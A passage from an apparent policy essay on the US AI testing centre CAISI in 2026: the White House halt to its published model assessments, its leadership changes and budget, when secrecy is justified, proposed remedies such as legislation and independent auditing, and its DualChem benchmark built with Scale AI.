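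ISED gives this interval for 83 correct answers out of 100, while the exact binomial method gives 74% to 90%. A rival model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of 79% to 93% by the same method, so a hospital shouldn't choose it for its higher score alone. A statement about an attack test should also include the number of attempts and whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

Longer reports need the same information. In its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) lists its own tests separately from the developer's self-reported results, which is helpful because a company's scores for its own model deserve less trust.

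### What CAISI published in 2026

The first restriction was the removal of a Commerce Department web page announcing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department made the announcement on 5 May, but the page had disappeared by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on advanced AI.

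President Trump signed the order on 2 June. A week later the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally.

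The officials may have wanted control as well as secrecy. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directed the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmarking process. The Journal's sources said some officials were upset because they thought CAISI was already doing this work.

CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on 23 July. Both reports appeared while the government was still implementing the order, whose voluntary testing framework was not ready until about the start of August. Either officials had relaxed the halt early or the halt did not apply to Chinese models.

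In August, unnamed members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Five Democratic senators raised a related problem in a letter on 3 August. They asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

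On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement.

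The Associated Press also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but that claim is too broad. The table separates results about particular models from guidance and methods.

| 2026 | Results about models | Guidance and methods |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 assessment | |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 assessment, with UK AISI | |
| 16 October | | Incident practices, with NSA and CISA |
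| 28 October | Scale AI's results on DualChem | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built with Scale AI |
| November | | NIST's report on a workshop about AI incidents |
| 24 November | | NIST's draft on uplift studies |

The guidance is substantial. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST now plans to update its main advice on responding to security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices even call for developers to share incident details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. But guidance on how to test a model doesn't show a hospital whether a particular model is safe. The centre had stopped regularly publishing its own results about models, and the Associated Press would have been right to say so.

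Even before the halt, the public saw only part of CAISI's testing.

### Leaders, staff and money

CAISI had three leaders between April and July. The first, Collin Burns, lasted four days before the White House had him removed. The Washington Post attributed his removal to his earlier job as a researcher at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, in July, between the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

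Other staff have left too, but the Associated Press doesn't say how many. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer's budget ratio is lower because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan in CAISI's funding, for a total of $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

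Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The difference in resources may explain this, though CAISI could have reported weaknesses that the companies kept confidential.

### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Critics worry that officials will alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security also overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

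There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, and altering one would be risky if a foreign institute could repeat the test. Withholding a finding is much easier, and the reported halt in June shows that officials were willing to do so. The Commerce Department was not a neutral host, since its secretary had presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance.

Others expect more prominence and perhaps more money if the centre works closely with the White House. CAISI lacked influence before. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access in June, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on that decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

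Little evidence supports the hopeful view so far. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months before the October report, which would be around April. If they accepted then, officials ordered the halt to public reports about two months into the arrangement, and the centre's budget was still $10 million in November. The critics' worry about muted findings is better supported, though a few months may be too short to judge whether the centre will gain influence.

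### When secrecy is justified

A government sometimes has good reason to keep a result secret. If testers find that a model can break into a common type of hospital network, and the government publishes this before hospitals can protect themselves, criminals will learn which model to use. Even a single published score from a weapons test might reveal what the government knows about making a weapon.

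These reasons can justify withholding details or delaying a report, but rarely permanent silence. The British ministers' warning about Mythos, for example, let companies prepare for more capable cyberattacks without seeing the attacks. An office that delays a report could announce that the test took place and set a date for reconsidering publication. An official whose policy might look bad because of the result should not decide whether to publish it.

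The goal of preventing attacks also doesn't explain well which reports appeared in July. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so a report on its abilities may help criminals more than a report on a closed American model would. The administration may have judged that warning the public about Chinese models was worth the risk, or it may have preferred those reports.

### What each remedy would fix

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or ignore. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety.

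The bill would protect publication better if it also required the centre to publish. For example, Congress could require a public summary of every evaluation within 90 days, or a confidential explanation to a committee if the centre withheld one. The new Congress may be more interested in this. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but it is unclear what they will do about AI.

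Outside review would give the public a source of results that doesn't depend on one government office. The draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo third-party audits twice a year, but it would not make them follow the auditors' recommendations. Breaking the Act's rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Outside reviewers could also check the centre itself, as UK AISI intended METR to do after its July incident. Joint tests provide some of the same protection, because an American official who wanted to suppress the Kimi K3 results would have had to persuade the British too.

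A developer could still choose a lenient auditor even if CAISI had a statute and developers had to hire auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and decide which firm audits which developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The federation prefers private auditors under government oversight partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies.

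Neutral assignment is the best part of this proposal, since an auditor who doesn't need to please a developer to get the next contract can be more honest. But a developer that expects a bad result could stay out of a voluntary scheme. A president who can pressure CAISI might also pressure a federal clearinghouse, although altering many private firms' reports would be harder. The clearinghouse would not restore CAISI's reports or replace its classified testing, so Congress would still need to protect the centre.

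### DualChem and the use of private companies

The centre already relies on a private company for some of its tests. It built the private benchmark DualChem with Scale AI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale contributed its experience in building evaluations. For an office with $10 million a year, this is a sensible way to build a difficult test.

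Scale tested the models and published the results itself. It expected models to refuse more often when they rated a question high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such pattern. This finding is a useful warning about safeguards, and Scale published it while the centre was publishing few results of its own.

Scale builds testing tools for private customers as well as governments. If one of those customers is a developer whose models the benchmark scores, Scale has a commercial reason to keep it happy. Even if Scale's staff are honest, their knowledge of the private questions could influence other work that Scale does for that customer and raise its score. Scale also benefits if governments decide they need more tests. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build such benchmarks "over and over again" in other fields, though he said that the government must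 analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

None of this is evidence that the DualChem results are wrong, but the centre could make them easier to trust. Scale could disclose which of the tested developers are its customers, as the Canadian conflict-of-interest rule would require. The centre could also run the models itself and keep some equally difficult questions that Scale has never seen. If a model did much worse on those, the centre should find out whether Scale's questions had leaked.
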